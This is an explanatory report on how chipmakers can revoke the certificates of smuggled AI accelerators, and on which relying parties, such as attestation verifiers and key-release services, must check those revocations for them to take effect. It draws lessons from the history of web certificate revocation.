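# Revoking the identities of diverted AI chips, and who must enforce the revocation

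## What revoking a chip's identity does, and what it leaves untouched

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most accelerators in large data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of these GPUs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Diversion means moving or using a chip in breach of the export rules or licence under which its seller supplied it, and smuggling is the most familiar form.

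Recent data-centre GPUs carry a cryptographic identity, which consists of a secret key inside the chip and a certificate in which the maker vouches for that key. If the chip is diverted, the maker can revoke the certificate, but the chip will still run. Like a cancelled passport, a revoked certificate has an effect only when someone checks it and refuses access.

### From the key to the check

A chip's identity rests on a pair of numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone can see. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that a signature came from the matching private key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a chip that signs a fresh message shows that it holds the private key.

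A public key alone doesn't show whether it belongs to a real GPU or to a laptop imitating one. The chip's maker therefore issues a device certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given kind. The body that signs certificates and publishes which ones it has revoked is the certificate authority (CA). Websites get their certificates from outside organisations, but a GPU's CA is normally its maker, and NVIDIA runs its own certificate system for its devices. The certificate format is old. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the internet standard for certificates and for lists of revoked ones.

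The maker connects each chip to its most important key through a chain of certificates, rather than signing every chip with that key. In NVIDIA's documentation for one of its networking units, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies authorities for the factories, and these certify the individual devices. Someone who trusts only the root can follow the signatures down to a device they have never seen. For a GPU, the chain has five links, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

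All of this assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its keys. A smuggler who extracted another chip's key could, in principle, make a revoked chip identify itself as that chip. Tee and Happel propose recognising GPUs by quirks of the hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

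In attestation, a chip uses its key to sign a report on its identity and on the firmware and settings it runs. A verifier, the service or program that checks such reports, first sends the chip a random number. The chip includes this number in its report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier then checks the signature, follows the certificate chain up to the maker's root, compares the chip's firmware measurements with the maker's reference values, and looks up whether the CA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

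Verification produces a set of findings. In the format that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines, these include the status of the device's certificate chain (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), the reason for any revocation, and an overall result of true or false. The findings go to the relying party, meaning whoever decides whether to trust, serve, host or buy the chip based on its certificate. One example is a hospital that sends patient records only to GPUs that pass attestation.

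The verifier and the relying party are often different organisations, and the evidence may pass through more than one verifier. For instance, Intel's verification service forwards evidence about NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA's service and includes the reply in its own result. Neither company decides what the customer does with that result.

### How a maker publishes a revocation

A CA revokes a certificate by publishing a statement that others should no longer trust it. The statement lists the certificate's serial number and when it was revoked, and may give a reason. Anyone who looks for the statement can find it, but the CA sends nothing to the chip. The chip still has its private key, so it can produce signatures that match its public key, and it computes at full speed.

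The older way to publish revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of revoked certificates that the CA issues at intervals. Red Hat's *CRL Extensions* reproduces a sample list issued on a Wednesday in July 2009 and due for replacement that Friday. A program that downloaded the list on Wednesday could go on using it for two days. It would miss a revocation made on Thursday unless the CA issued a new list early and the program happened to fetch it.

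The other way is to check one certificate at a time, using the protocol (OCSP) that Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013) specify in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*. The checking program sends the certificate's identifier to the CA's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means at least that the CA has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number, but it does not by itself establish that the CA ever issued one. "Unknown" usually means that the program has asked the wrong server, and the program can then try another source.

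OCSP answers are fresher than lists, but they can also go out of date. The server may prepare them in advance, and each includes the time when newer information will be available. The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, for the company's own status service, covers exactly one day. Under the standard, the checking program suspends acceptance of the certificate until an answer arrives. If none arrives, real software either accepts the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or refuses it (hard-fail).

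A CA that is unsure about a certificate can place it on hold, a reversible revocation that suspends trust while someone settles the question. Wikipedia's *Certificate revocation list* gives the example of a user who may have lost a private key. If the key is found and nobody else had access to it, the CA lifts the hold and the certificate is valid again. The rules for public website certificates forbid holds, as Mozilla notes, but they don't apply to a chipmaker running its own system. NVIDIA's verifier raises a specific warning for a certificate on hold. OCSP reports both holds and permanent revocations as "revoked" and gives the hold as the reason, so a relying party that doesn't check the reason will reject the chip in either case.

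None of the standard reasons for revoking a certificate, such as a compromised key, a replaced certificate or a withdrawn privilege, quite fits a smuggled GPU. The system developed around the danger that a key would fall into the wrong hands and its signatures could no longer be trusted. A diverted chip's key is still where it should be, and its certificate is still accurate, because the chip is a genuine GPU of the stated kind wherever it is located. A maker that revokes the certificate is using a statement about the chip's authenticity to object to who holds it.

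### Four things that revocation is not

A chip keeps running after its identity is revoked. Switching it off remotely would require circuitry in the chip that obeys a command, or that stops work when permission runs out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described "operating licenses" of the second kind, which would tie a chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically (CNAS, 2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, including a design that scatters thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, and rates on-chip metering of this kind as still needing research and development. Revocation requires no such circuitry, so a maker can do it to chips already in the field.

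Revoking a chip's identity is different from putting its server's serial number on a list of stolen ones, because that serial number is a label that people can copy. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers with notice of an inspection had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who checked only the serial numbers would have accepted those machines. A check that made each GPU sign a fresh number would have been much harder to fool, because copying a label does not copy the GPU's private key. Certificates have serial numbers too, and revocation lists contain those rather than the servers' numbers. A maker who wants to revoke the chips in a particular server therefore needs a record of which certificates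 went into it.

Makers also revoke firmware. NVIDIA's verifier checks separate certificate chains for the device, for the reference values of its driver (the software through which the computer operates the GPU) and for those of its start-up firmware. If the driver's or firmware's certificate is revoked, usually because the version is no longer fit for use, the user can install another version, and the same chip can then pass. If the problem is in the device's chain, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement, but a user who ignores this still has a working GPU. Revoking a factory's certificate would cast doubt on every chip certified under it, so a maker that wants to target a few dozen GPUs has to revoke each one's device certificate.

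Finally, certificates expire on a date the CA sets when it signs them, and anyone can check that date against a clock without asking a server. Expiry is routine and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. In NVIDIA's sample, for example, the certificate used to sign status responses was valid from October 2023 to October 2026 and then expired as scheduled. NVIDIA's remote verifier returns different error codes for expired and revoked certificates. The chip keeps running after its certificate expires, whereas an expired operating licence would stop it, because the chip would check the licence itself.

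### Why someone has to read it

Revocation, as distinct from its four lookalikes, is a signed record on the maker's server. It restrains a chip only if someone reads the record and can withhold something the chip's holder wants. A checkpoint is a place where a relying party reads a chip's status and can refuse the chip. Revocation has no effect on a chip that never passes through a checkpoint.

Revoking a chip's identity has an effect only if someone who checks the revocation list also withholds something the holder cannot easily do without. A researcher who scans the list every morning has nothing to withhold. A data-centre landlord can withhold power, cooling or a network connection, but will not do so if nobody at the firm looks up the chip's certificate.

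Revocation could also hurt the holder by lowering the chip's resale price, but only if buyers check the chip's status and care about it. This harm still requires a checkpoint, which is the sale, with the buyer as the relying party. In a market where nobody checks, a revoked GPU should sell for about the same price as any other.

### Why the question is live

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source, but the figure is close to the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of those chips are newer and faster than NVIDIA's H100, the usual yardstick, so Epoch AI puts the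 total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The width of that interval reflects real uncertainty. On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, discounted that total for allegations that might be false or overstated, and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each might sell. The scaling-up has a large effect on the estimate and the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's middle guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 378,000 chips, well inside Epoch AI's range. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, calls the diversion itself "indisputable"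 and its exact volume unknown. It seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of chips have been diverted, but not to give a more exact figure.

These chips are hard to track because of how they are sold. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, explains in the interview with Tavenner that the designer often does not sell to the end user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. When a chip disappears, its maker may never have dealt with the people who have it. A large part of revocation's appeal is that the maker can revoke a certificate without knowing where the chip is or who is using it.

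Policymakers have so far put more effort into finding diverted chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require makers to verify where their chips are, and CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. But finding a GPU in the wrong country doesn't stop it from running, and someone must still decide from abroad what to do about it.

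### An invented case: 64 missing GPUs

Suppose a distributor sells eight servers, each with eight GPUs, to a firm in Malaysia. Months later, an inspector visits the data centre named in the sale papers and the servers are not there. This example is invented, but the setting is plausible. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An order of 64 GPUs is fairly small, since one Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 at a time.

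The inspector knows only that the servers are missing. They may be in Shenzhen, or the firm may have moved them to another building without updating its records. Real audits face the same uncertainty on a far larger scale. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that NVIDIA could not find about 50,000 of the chips that one Singaporean customer had imported. After visiting more warehouses, NVIDIA said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

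The maker looks up the 64 device certificates and places them on hold. This has no immediate effect on the GPUs, so if they were training a model, they go on training it.

Several parties might enforce the hold against whoever has the chips. An attestation verifier could report it, and a key-release service, which gives decryption keys only to machines that pass attestation, could withhold them. The maker could build a check into its drivers, firmware updates or software licence servers. Cloud companies and hosting firms could check the certificates before taking the machines in, and customers could do so before renting or buying them. The chip itself could also enforce the hold if its designers made it stop or slow down without a current operating licence.

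## How certificate revocation failed on the web: soft-fail checks and stale lists

Web browsers have dealt with revoked certificates since the 1990s, so the web has the longest record of how revocation works when it depends on someone else checking. The browser is the relying party, and the main danger is an impostor. Someone who steals a bank's private key can copy the bank's site, present its real certificate and sign with the stolen key. The bank can ask its CA to revoke the certificate, but customers remain at risk until their browsers detect the revocation, which many browsers failed to do for years.

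### How a browser finds out

When a browser opens a secure connection, the site sends its certificate, which usually contains the address of the CA's revocation list. The browser can download the list, check the CA's signature and the list's dates, and search for the certificate's serial number. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific, goes through these steps with a list from Let's Encrypt, the CA that issues the most certificates. A browser would have had to download all 1,562 entries in the list to look up one site. The list was valid for nine days, so a saved copy could be more than a week out of date.

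Some lists were far larger. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months and found that entries averaged 38 bytes. Half the lists were under 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates, and the median certificate's list was 51 kB. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB, and few people would wait for that download before a page opened. Size is still a concern for CAs. DigiCert is due to split its lists into parts of about 9.5 MB each on 15 September 2026, according to its *Change log*.

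OCSP avoids the large download, since a reply is typically under 1 kB. It became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer did not turn it on by default until 2006, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. The query also delays the page; in 2012 the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second. Each query reveals to the CA which site someone at a particular internet address is about to visit, and browsers usually send it unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read it too. APNIC's sample reply was valid for seven days, so it could be nearly as stale as APNIC's list.

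OCSP also needs the CA's server to be running when someone opens a page. On 15 April 2026, a fault disrupted the OCSP servers of Google's CA for 82 minutes (Google Trust Services, *Incident affecting OCSP*, 2026). A browser that required a new OCSP response every time could have blocked visitors from sites with valid certificates.

### Langley's argument against soft-fail

Hard-fail is the cautious choice when a revocation check gets no answer, but browsers avoided it. Google engineer Adam Langley explained why in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. A hotel's wifi may require guests to sign in on a secure page while blocking every other address, including the CA's. A hard-failing browser could not check the sign-in page's certificate, so it could not open the page. Most browsers soft-failed instead and opened it.

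Langley argued that soft-failing made the check worthless against the attack it was supposed to stop. To use a stolen key, an impostor has to intercept the visitor's traffic and redirect it, for instance by running the wifi network. Someone in that position can usually block the query to the CA as well. The browser then gets no answer, soft-fails, and shows the visitor the false site. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because the query goes through when nobody is attacking and the visitor doesn't need it.

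Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that an attacker might control the route to the site but not the route to the CA. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, answered by considering attackers at increasing distances from the visitor. The visitor's internet provider carries traffic to both the site and the CA. The two routes may split beyond the provider, but a large network operator can falsify routing information and capture the revocation queries too. The check can work when the attacker is close to the site's own server, as Langley concedes in his blog post, but an attacker there can get new certificates for the site from other CAs and doesn't need the revoked one.

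This is a strong argument against soft-fail, but not against hard-fail or a browser that already has the list before the attack begins. Liu and colleagues preferred hard-fail. They thought it would warn users more clearly and put pressure on CAs with unreliable servers. They also thought the networks that already distribute web content could keep revocation data available. Google instead stopped most online checks. Chrome still doesn't generally make them, according to Chromium, the open-source project it is built on.

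### What researchers measured after Heartbleed

In April 2014 a bug called Heartbleed tested the whole revocation system. The bug was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and let an outsider read up to 64 kB of a server's memory at a time, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. The owners of affected sites had to update the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

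In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) measured how many certificates site owners replaced and revoked after the announcement of the Heartbleed flaw. They used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet's addresses to examine the certificates of the million most popular domains. They counted 107,712 certificates as vulnerable because they were older than the announcement, had not expired by the end of April, and had appeared on at least one server with the flaw. Three weeks after the announcement, site owners had replaced about 27% of these and revoked fewer than 13%. Among the replacements that the researchers attributed to Heartbleed, 4.1% reused the old key, so a stolen copy of the key would have worked with the new certificate too.

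The CAs' publishing schedules did not cause the delay. When the researchers downloaded the lists, 95% of the CAs had signed a new one within the previous 24 hours. Revocations also dropped every weekend, which suggests that they were waiting either for owners to report their keys or for the CAs' staff to process the reports.

Liu and colleagues extended the study to browsers. Across 74 scans between October 2013 and March 2015, they found that CAs had revoked over 8% of unexpired certificates, compared with just over 1% before Heartbleed. They also ran 244 test cases on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The tests varied the length of the certificate chain, the method of revocation and how the CA's server failed to respond. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate properly and refused those whose status it could not obtain. No mobile browser checked at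 all. Two Android browsers requested a copy of the CA's answer from the site, but connected even when that answer was "revoked".

Browsers have changed a great deal since then, so those results are out of date. The human delays are more likely to carry over to chips, because a chip maker also has to wait for someone to report a diverted GPU and for someone to decide to revoke it.

### Stapled answers and pushed lists

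The Android browsers were requesting a "stapled" response. In stapling, the site fetches the CA's signed answer from time to time and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The visitor makes no separate query, which removes most of the delay and stops the CA from learning who visits. Few sites adopted stapling. In March 2015, only about 3% of certificates were hosted solely on servers that supported it.

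An impostor can leave out the staple, and a soft-failing browser will accept the certificate without it. A certificate can carry a "Must-Staple" mark, which means browsers should refuse it if the staple is missing. Very few site owners requested the mark, and Let's Encrypt announced in *Ending OCSP* that it would reject such requests from 7 May 2025. The idea may suit chips better, because whoever presents the certificate must get a recent "good" from the CA, and the holder of a revoked chip can't get one.

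Google instead collects revocations from the CAs' lists and sends a selection, called a CRLSet, to browsers in advance through Chrome's update system. To hide a revocation, an attacker then has to block updates continuously from the time it is issued, which is much harder than blocking one query during an attack. But Google keeps the file small by leaving most revocations out. Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of 11.5 million revoked certificates in it. Ten years later the share was still about 1%, or 35,000 out of four million, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

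In 2015 Google included in Chrome's CRLSet only revocations that gave no specific reason or reported a compromise, such as a stolen key. It left out certificate holds and withdrawn privileges, the standard reasons that come closest to describing a smuggled GPU. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) suggests that revocation for a new type of web certificate could cover only compromised keys. A chipmaker can set its own rules, but a relying party that copied Chrome's filter would miss most diverted chips.

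### CRLite's compressed filters

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted to send every revocation to browsers. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this, but the files were too large for Mozilla to turn it on for everyone. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes the version that solved this problem.

Mozilla's server starts with public logs of the certificates that CAs have issued, which include valid certificates as well as revoked ones. It uses them to build a two-stage filter. The first stage is a compact test that every revoked certificate passes, but a small share of valid ones also pass by chance. Because the server has the full set, it can find these false matches in advance. The second stage stores roughly one bit for each certificate that passed the first, to separate the revoked from the valid. The browser runs both tests on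 the user's computer, and the answer is exact for every certificate the filter covers.

To estimate the size, suppose there are *r* revoked certificates and *v* valid ones, and the first stage lets through one valid certificate in every 2^*k*. The first stage needs about *rk* bits and the second about *r* + *v*/2^*k*. In November 2024 the web had over 8 million revoked certificates and over 900 million valid ones. With *k* = 6, about 14 million valid certificates pass the first stage, which needs 48 million bits. The second needs 22 million, bringing the total to just under 9 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by encoding each issuer's certificates separately, which saves space because some issuers revoke far more often than others.

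Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and brought it to Android in Firefox 145, according to its *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). The browser updates its data every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day on average, whereas the full set of revocation lists is about 300 MB. An attacker can't defeat CRLite by blocking a query, because the browser doesn't send one.

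### The end of OCSP and the move to short-lived certificates

With lists practical again, CAs began to close their OCSP servers. Let's Encrypt turned its service off on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because even a CA that chooses not to record who visits which site could do so by accident or be compelled to by a government. The service also took a lot of resources to run, and at its peak it handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google's CA gave another reason in *April 2025* (Google Trust Services, 2025): signing OCSP answers uses capacity that a CA needs for issuing replacement certificates after a mass revocation.

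Certificates can also be so short-lived that there is little need to revoke them. Langley proposed making them valid for only a few days, an idea APNIC traces to ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). The CA would "revoke" a certificate by declining to renew it. Since checking an expiry date needs no server, an attacker would gain nothing by blocking the connection to the CA. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates available to everyone, and McPherrin (2026) gives unreliable revocation as one reason in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. These certificates are optional, but Let's Encrypt will also cut its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

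APNIC doubts that any of this is fast enough. Attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours, and APNIC describes web revocation as "same-week service in a nanosecond world". Speed matters much less for a diverted cluster, which may run for years. A chipmaker could issue device certificates that last a week and stop renewing them for missing GPUs, but a relying party would still have to check the expiry date.

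### How long a diverted chip stays trusted

The time between a chip's diversion and the point when every relying party that checks will have the news is at most:

exposure = detection delay + decision delay + publication interval + cache lifetime

Detection delay runs from the diversion until someone notices it, and decision delay runs from then until the maker decides to revoke. The publication interval is the longest wait for the next list. The cache lifetime is how long a relying party may keep using a saved copy, and it counts in full because the relying party may have fetched the old list just before the new one came out.

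In this example, the inspector finds the 64 GPUs missing after 60 days. The maker then takes 10 days to decide on a hold. It publishes a list every day, and relying parties may keep a copy for 7 days. The exposure is therefore up to 78 days, or nearly 5,000 GPU-days of computing. Changing these illustrative values one or two at a time shows which delays matter.

| Scenario | Detection | Decision | Publication | Cache | Total |
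|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting values | 60 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 78 days |
| Hourly lists, one-day cache | 60 | 10 | 0.04 | 1 | 71 days |
| Instant publication, no cache | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 days |
| Decision in two days | 60 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 70 days |
| Detection in 30 days | 30 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 48 days |

Even a perfect distribution system would save only 8 days out of 78. The maker could save as much by deciding in two days instead of ten, and could save 30 days by finding the diversion in half the time. Heartbleed was similar. The first flawed version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, so servers' keys were at risk for two years before the public announcement. A day-old revocation list added very little to that exposure.

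The total can also be far longer than 78 days. Epoch AI's middle guess was that only about a quarter of diversion is ever detected, and for the rest the detection delay has no end. Under soft-fail, a relying party keeps accepting chips when it can't get a new list, so anyone who can block the download can keep the old copy in use indefinitely. Hard-fail limits the use of an old copy to seven days.

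### How far the comparison holds for chips

A web visitor wants the revocation check to work because it protects them from impostors, but the holder of a diverted chip wants it to fail, and controls the building, network and computer that contain the chip. If the checking software runs on that computer and soft-fails, the holder can defeat it with one firewall rule. A hard-fail check is more difficult to defeat, but the holder may still be able to alter the software, or set the clock back so that an old list looks current.

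Revocation checks are much more reliable when an outsider runs them on their own equipment. A hospital that tests a remote GPU before sending it patient records can fetch the revocation list over its own connection, which the chip's holder normally can't block. Langley's argument depends on the attacker controlling the route to the CA, so it is weak here.

The case for soft-fail is also weaker for chips. A browser has to work on hotel wifi and handle any of hundreds of millions of certificates from many CAs. A company that checks GPUs deals with a handful of makers, usually over a stable connection. It can download a revocation list every day, keep using its last copy if a download fails, and refuse all chips only once that copy expires. An 82-minute outage like Google's would then cause no trouble. A longer cache lifetime protects against longer outages, but it also means a revoked chip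 may be accepted for longer. When detection takes two months, a few extra days seem acceptable.

The lists would be small. At 38 bytes per entry, the 64 missing GPUs would add about 2.4 kB. If a maker somehow identified and revoked all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China, their entries would take up about 18 MB, which any data centre could download daily without compression. A maker could also use compressed filters, which work for devices as well as websites. *Atlas* (2026), a system for authenticating internet-connected devices from different manufacturers, publishes one for each vendor so that revocation can be checked without querying the CA. Because complete lists would be so small, a relying party has no good reason to settle for a partial list like Chrome's.

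Revocation also has a more lasting effect on a chip than on a website. A website's owner can generate a new key and get a certificate for it, so revoking the old certificate mainly hurts whoever stole the old key. The holder of a GPU can't simply replace its built-in key or take it to a rival CA.

That makes it harsher on an honest owner when the maker revokes a chip by mistake, though the maker can correct the mistake by lifting a hold or signing a new certificate for the same key. Reusing a key was a mistake after Heartbleed, because a thief might have had a copy. But if the maker revoked a chip only because it wrongly believed the chip had been smuggled, the key is still secret and the maker can safely certify it again.

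## Attestation verifiers and key-release services as checkpoints

NVIDIA already runs a service that checks whether a GPU's certificate is revoked or on hold. The company built it for confidential computing, which lets people run a program on someone else's machine without the owner being able to read their data. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, and the GPU also protects the work it does. Before customers send secret data to the virtual machine, they want evidence that the hardware is genuine. Attestation provides that evidence, including the chip's revocation status.

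### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's licence terms for confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2026) define the three NVIDIA services involved in attestation. The Remote Attestation Service checks a device's report and returns a signed pass or fail. A second service publishes reference measurements, the known-good states of NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. The OCSP service gives the status of certificates that NVIDIA has issued. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the OCSP service opened in July 2023 with certificates for the H100 and its software, and in August 2024 it added certificates for the switch chips that connect GPUs within a server.

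To check a GPU in a distant data centre, a customer's software sends a random number to the GPU's server, and the GPU's driver obtains the signed report and the certificates. The driver has to run on the same server as the GPU (Intel, 2026), so whoever holds the chip controls the software that carries its report. They can block or delay the report, but any change to it would invalidate the signature.

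The report and certificates then go to the Remote Attestation Service, which checks the random number, the signature and the certificate chain. It also compares the measurements, which are short fingerprints of the software's code and settings, with two reference files it downloads, one for the driver version in use and one for the start-up firmware. A GPU with altered firmware fails this comparison even if its certificate is valid.

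The service sends OCSP queries for the certificates in the device, driver and firmware chains, but only the responses for the device chain can reveal a hold on a diverted chip. It then signs its findings and returns them to the customer, who can check NVIDIA's signature before relying on them.

### What the result shows about a hold

For each chain, NVIDIA's current results format gives the status, the reason for any revocation, the expiry date and the OCSP answer. It also shows whether the answer had a valid signature and whether it repeated a random number that the verifier sent with the query. A repeated number shows that the server has only just produced the answer. For one of the 64 missing GPUs, the device chain would show "revoked" with a hold as the reason, while the driver and firmware chains could both be valid.

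An older format, version 2, reports only true or false for the device's certificate chain. False could mean that a certificate is revoked or expired, comes from outside NVIDIA's system, or doesn't match the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the guide to its command-line verifier, lists version 2 as the default. In both versions, the warning about a certificate on hold doesn't identify the certificate.

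This ambiguity matters because NVIDIA already uses holds for another purpose. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, a hold on a reference file's certificate marks the driver or firmware as early-access software. NVIDIA lets customers who want to run such software choose to accept held certificates. The option is off by default in NVIDIA's Python toolkit, where it covers only the certificates in reference files.

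The newer toolkit describes its setting more broadly, as "whether to allow certificate hold revocations", but explains only the early-access case. If the setting also covers device certificates, a customer who turned it on to try a new driver could admit a GPU that NVIDIA had put on hold as missing. A careful relying party would check the device chain's status separately and refuse any chip on hold, even if it allows holds for software. NVIDIA could help by documenting that the setting never applies to devices.

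In Intel's sample results, the GPUs' device certificates are valid until December 31, 9999. The maker therefore can't withdraw trust by declining to renew them and has to publish a revocation.

### How key release turns a result into a refusal

AI companies often protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by keeping them on servers they control and selling access over the internet. Some customers would rather not send their data to those servers. For them, NVIDIA's *Introduction* proposes a design in which the AI company sends its model to hardware the customer controls and keeps the weights secret through confidential computing. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for voice models in regulated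 industries.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how this works:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and sets a policy for releasing the key.
2. The data centre's operator starts the software in a confidential virtual machine, and the software asks the key-release service for the key.
3. The verifier checks evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software, and rejects it if the firmware is unexpected or the data supporting it has been withdrawn.
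4. If everything passes, the service sends the key over a secure channel into the virtual machine, where the software reads the model in protected memory.

The operator can then run the model for its users but can't read it, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains.

A key-release service's refusal is hard to get around, because the encrypted weights are useless without the key and even a very large cluster couldn't feasibly guess it. If one hosting company turns a smuggler away, another may take the machines, but only the model's owner can authorise the release of the key. Key release is therefore the strongest checkpoint for revocation in use today, although it protects only models and data encrypted in this way.

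The model's owner also has its own reason to refuse, since it wants to keep the weights secret and a revoked certificate may mean that someone has extracted the chip's private key. The owner will turn away a diverted GPU even if it doesn't care about export controls, as long as its verifier reports the hold and its policy treats a hold as a failure.

### The 64 GPUs ask for a model

Suppose the holder of the 64 missing GPUs offers them for rent, and a medical software company agrees to run its encrypted diagnostic model on them. The company runs its key-release service on its own equipment. As in the earlier example, the maker puts the certificates on hold 70 days after the diversion. The company tries to start its model on day 75.

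Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so each of the eight servers can send one request. The GPUs' signatures are valid and their firmware is up to date, but the OCSP server returns "revoked" for every device certificate. The company's policy requires a pass, so the key-release service withholds the key. The servers can't read the files, but the holder can still use the GPUs for something else right away.

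Spreading the held GPUs among clean ones wouldn't help much. Intel's format gives one overall result for all the GPUs in a request, and in its sample a single GPU with the wrong software versions makes that result false. One held GPU in a server of eight should have the same effect, though a customer could read the individual results and accept the other seven. The maker could also put the missing servers' switch chips on hold, since those chips have device certificates too. In NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the sample result for a switch includes the revocation status of the switch's certificate.

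Suppose the company instead starts its model on day 40. Nobody has noticed the diversion yet, so the certificates are good and the service releases the key. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a hold on day 70 wouldn't affect the running model. The company could disable the key once it heard about the diversion. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes tests in which a model must fail to decrypt at startup if its owner has disabled the key, but the holder could avoid this by not restarting the model.

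Repeated checks would close most of this gap. The company builds the software that runs its model, and the holder can't alter that software without failing attestation. The company could program it to erase the key and the weights unless the GPUs pass a new check at set intervals. If the verifier may use a status answer up to a day old, a daily check would stop the model by day 72, and a check every 30 days would stop it by day 101. With a check only at startup, the model could run until the machine failed or lost power.

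### Where soft-fail returns

NVIDIA's key-release design is meant to hard-fail. Its acceptance tests require attestation to fail before key release when supporting data is missing or out of date, and its list of failure modes includes missing or expired revocation data. NVIDIA's remote service also returns an error code and an empty result if it can't reach the OCSP server or the server answers "unknown", so an attacker can't pass attestation by blocking the status query.

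The weak point is how relying parties use attestation results. By default, Intel's service issues a signed token even when the evidence doesn't meet the customer's policy. The token lists the unmet policy, and the customer's code has to read that list. One of Intel's sample tokens describes a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories against it. Because the token still has a valid signature, a program that checked only for Intel's signature would accept that machine.

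Key-release services can have loose policies too. The permissive profile in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* allows all requests. Red Hat intends it for development and testing and offers a restricted profile for production, but a company that forgot to switch would release its key even to a revoked GPU. False alarms can also lead people to loosen their settings. NVIDIA acknowledges, for example, that some healthy GPUs have failed attestation after memory repairs.

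Other settings affect how fresh the status is. NVIDIA's local verifier normally sends a random number with each OCSP query, but the user can turn this off and can also direct queries to a different address. If the user did both, an impostor at that address couldn't forge an answer without NVIDIA's signing key, but could replay a genuine "good" from before the hold until it expired, which takes a day in NVIDIA's sample. The example command in NVIDIA's OCSP documentation omits the random number and doesn't verify the answer. That is fine for a demonstration, but a relying party that copied the command would have no protection against a holder who controls the connection.

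### Air-gapped sites and stored answers

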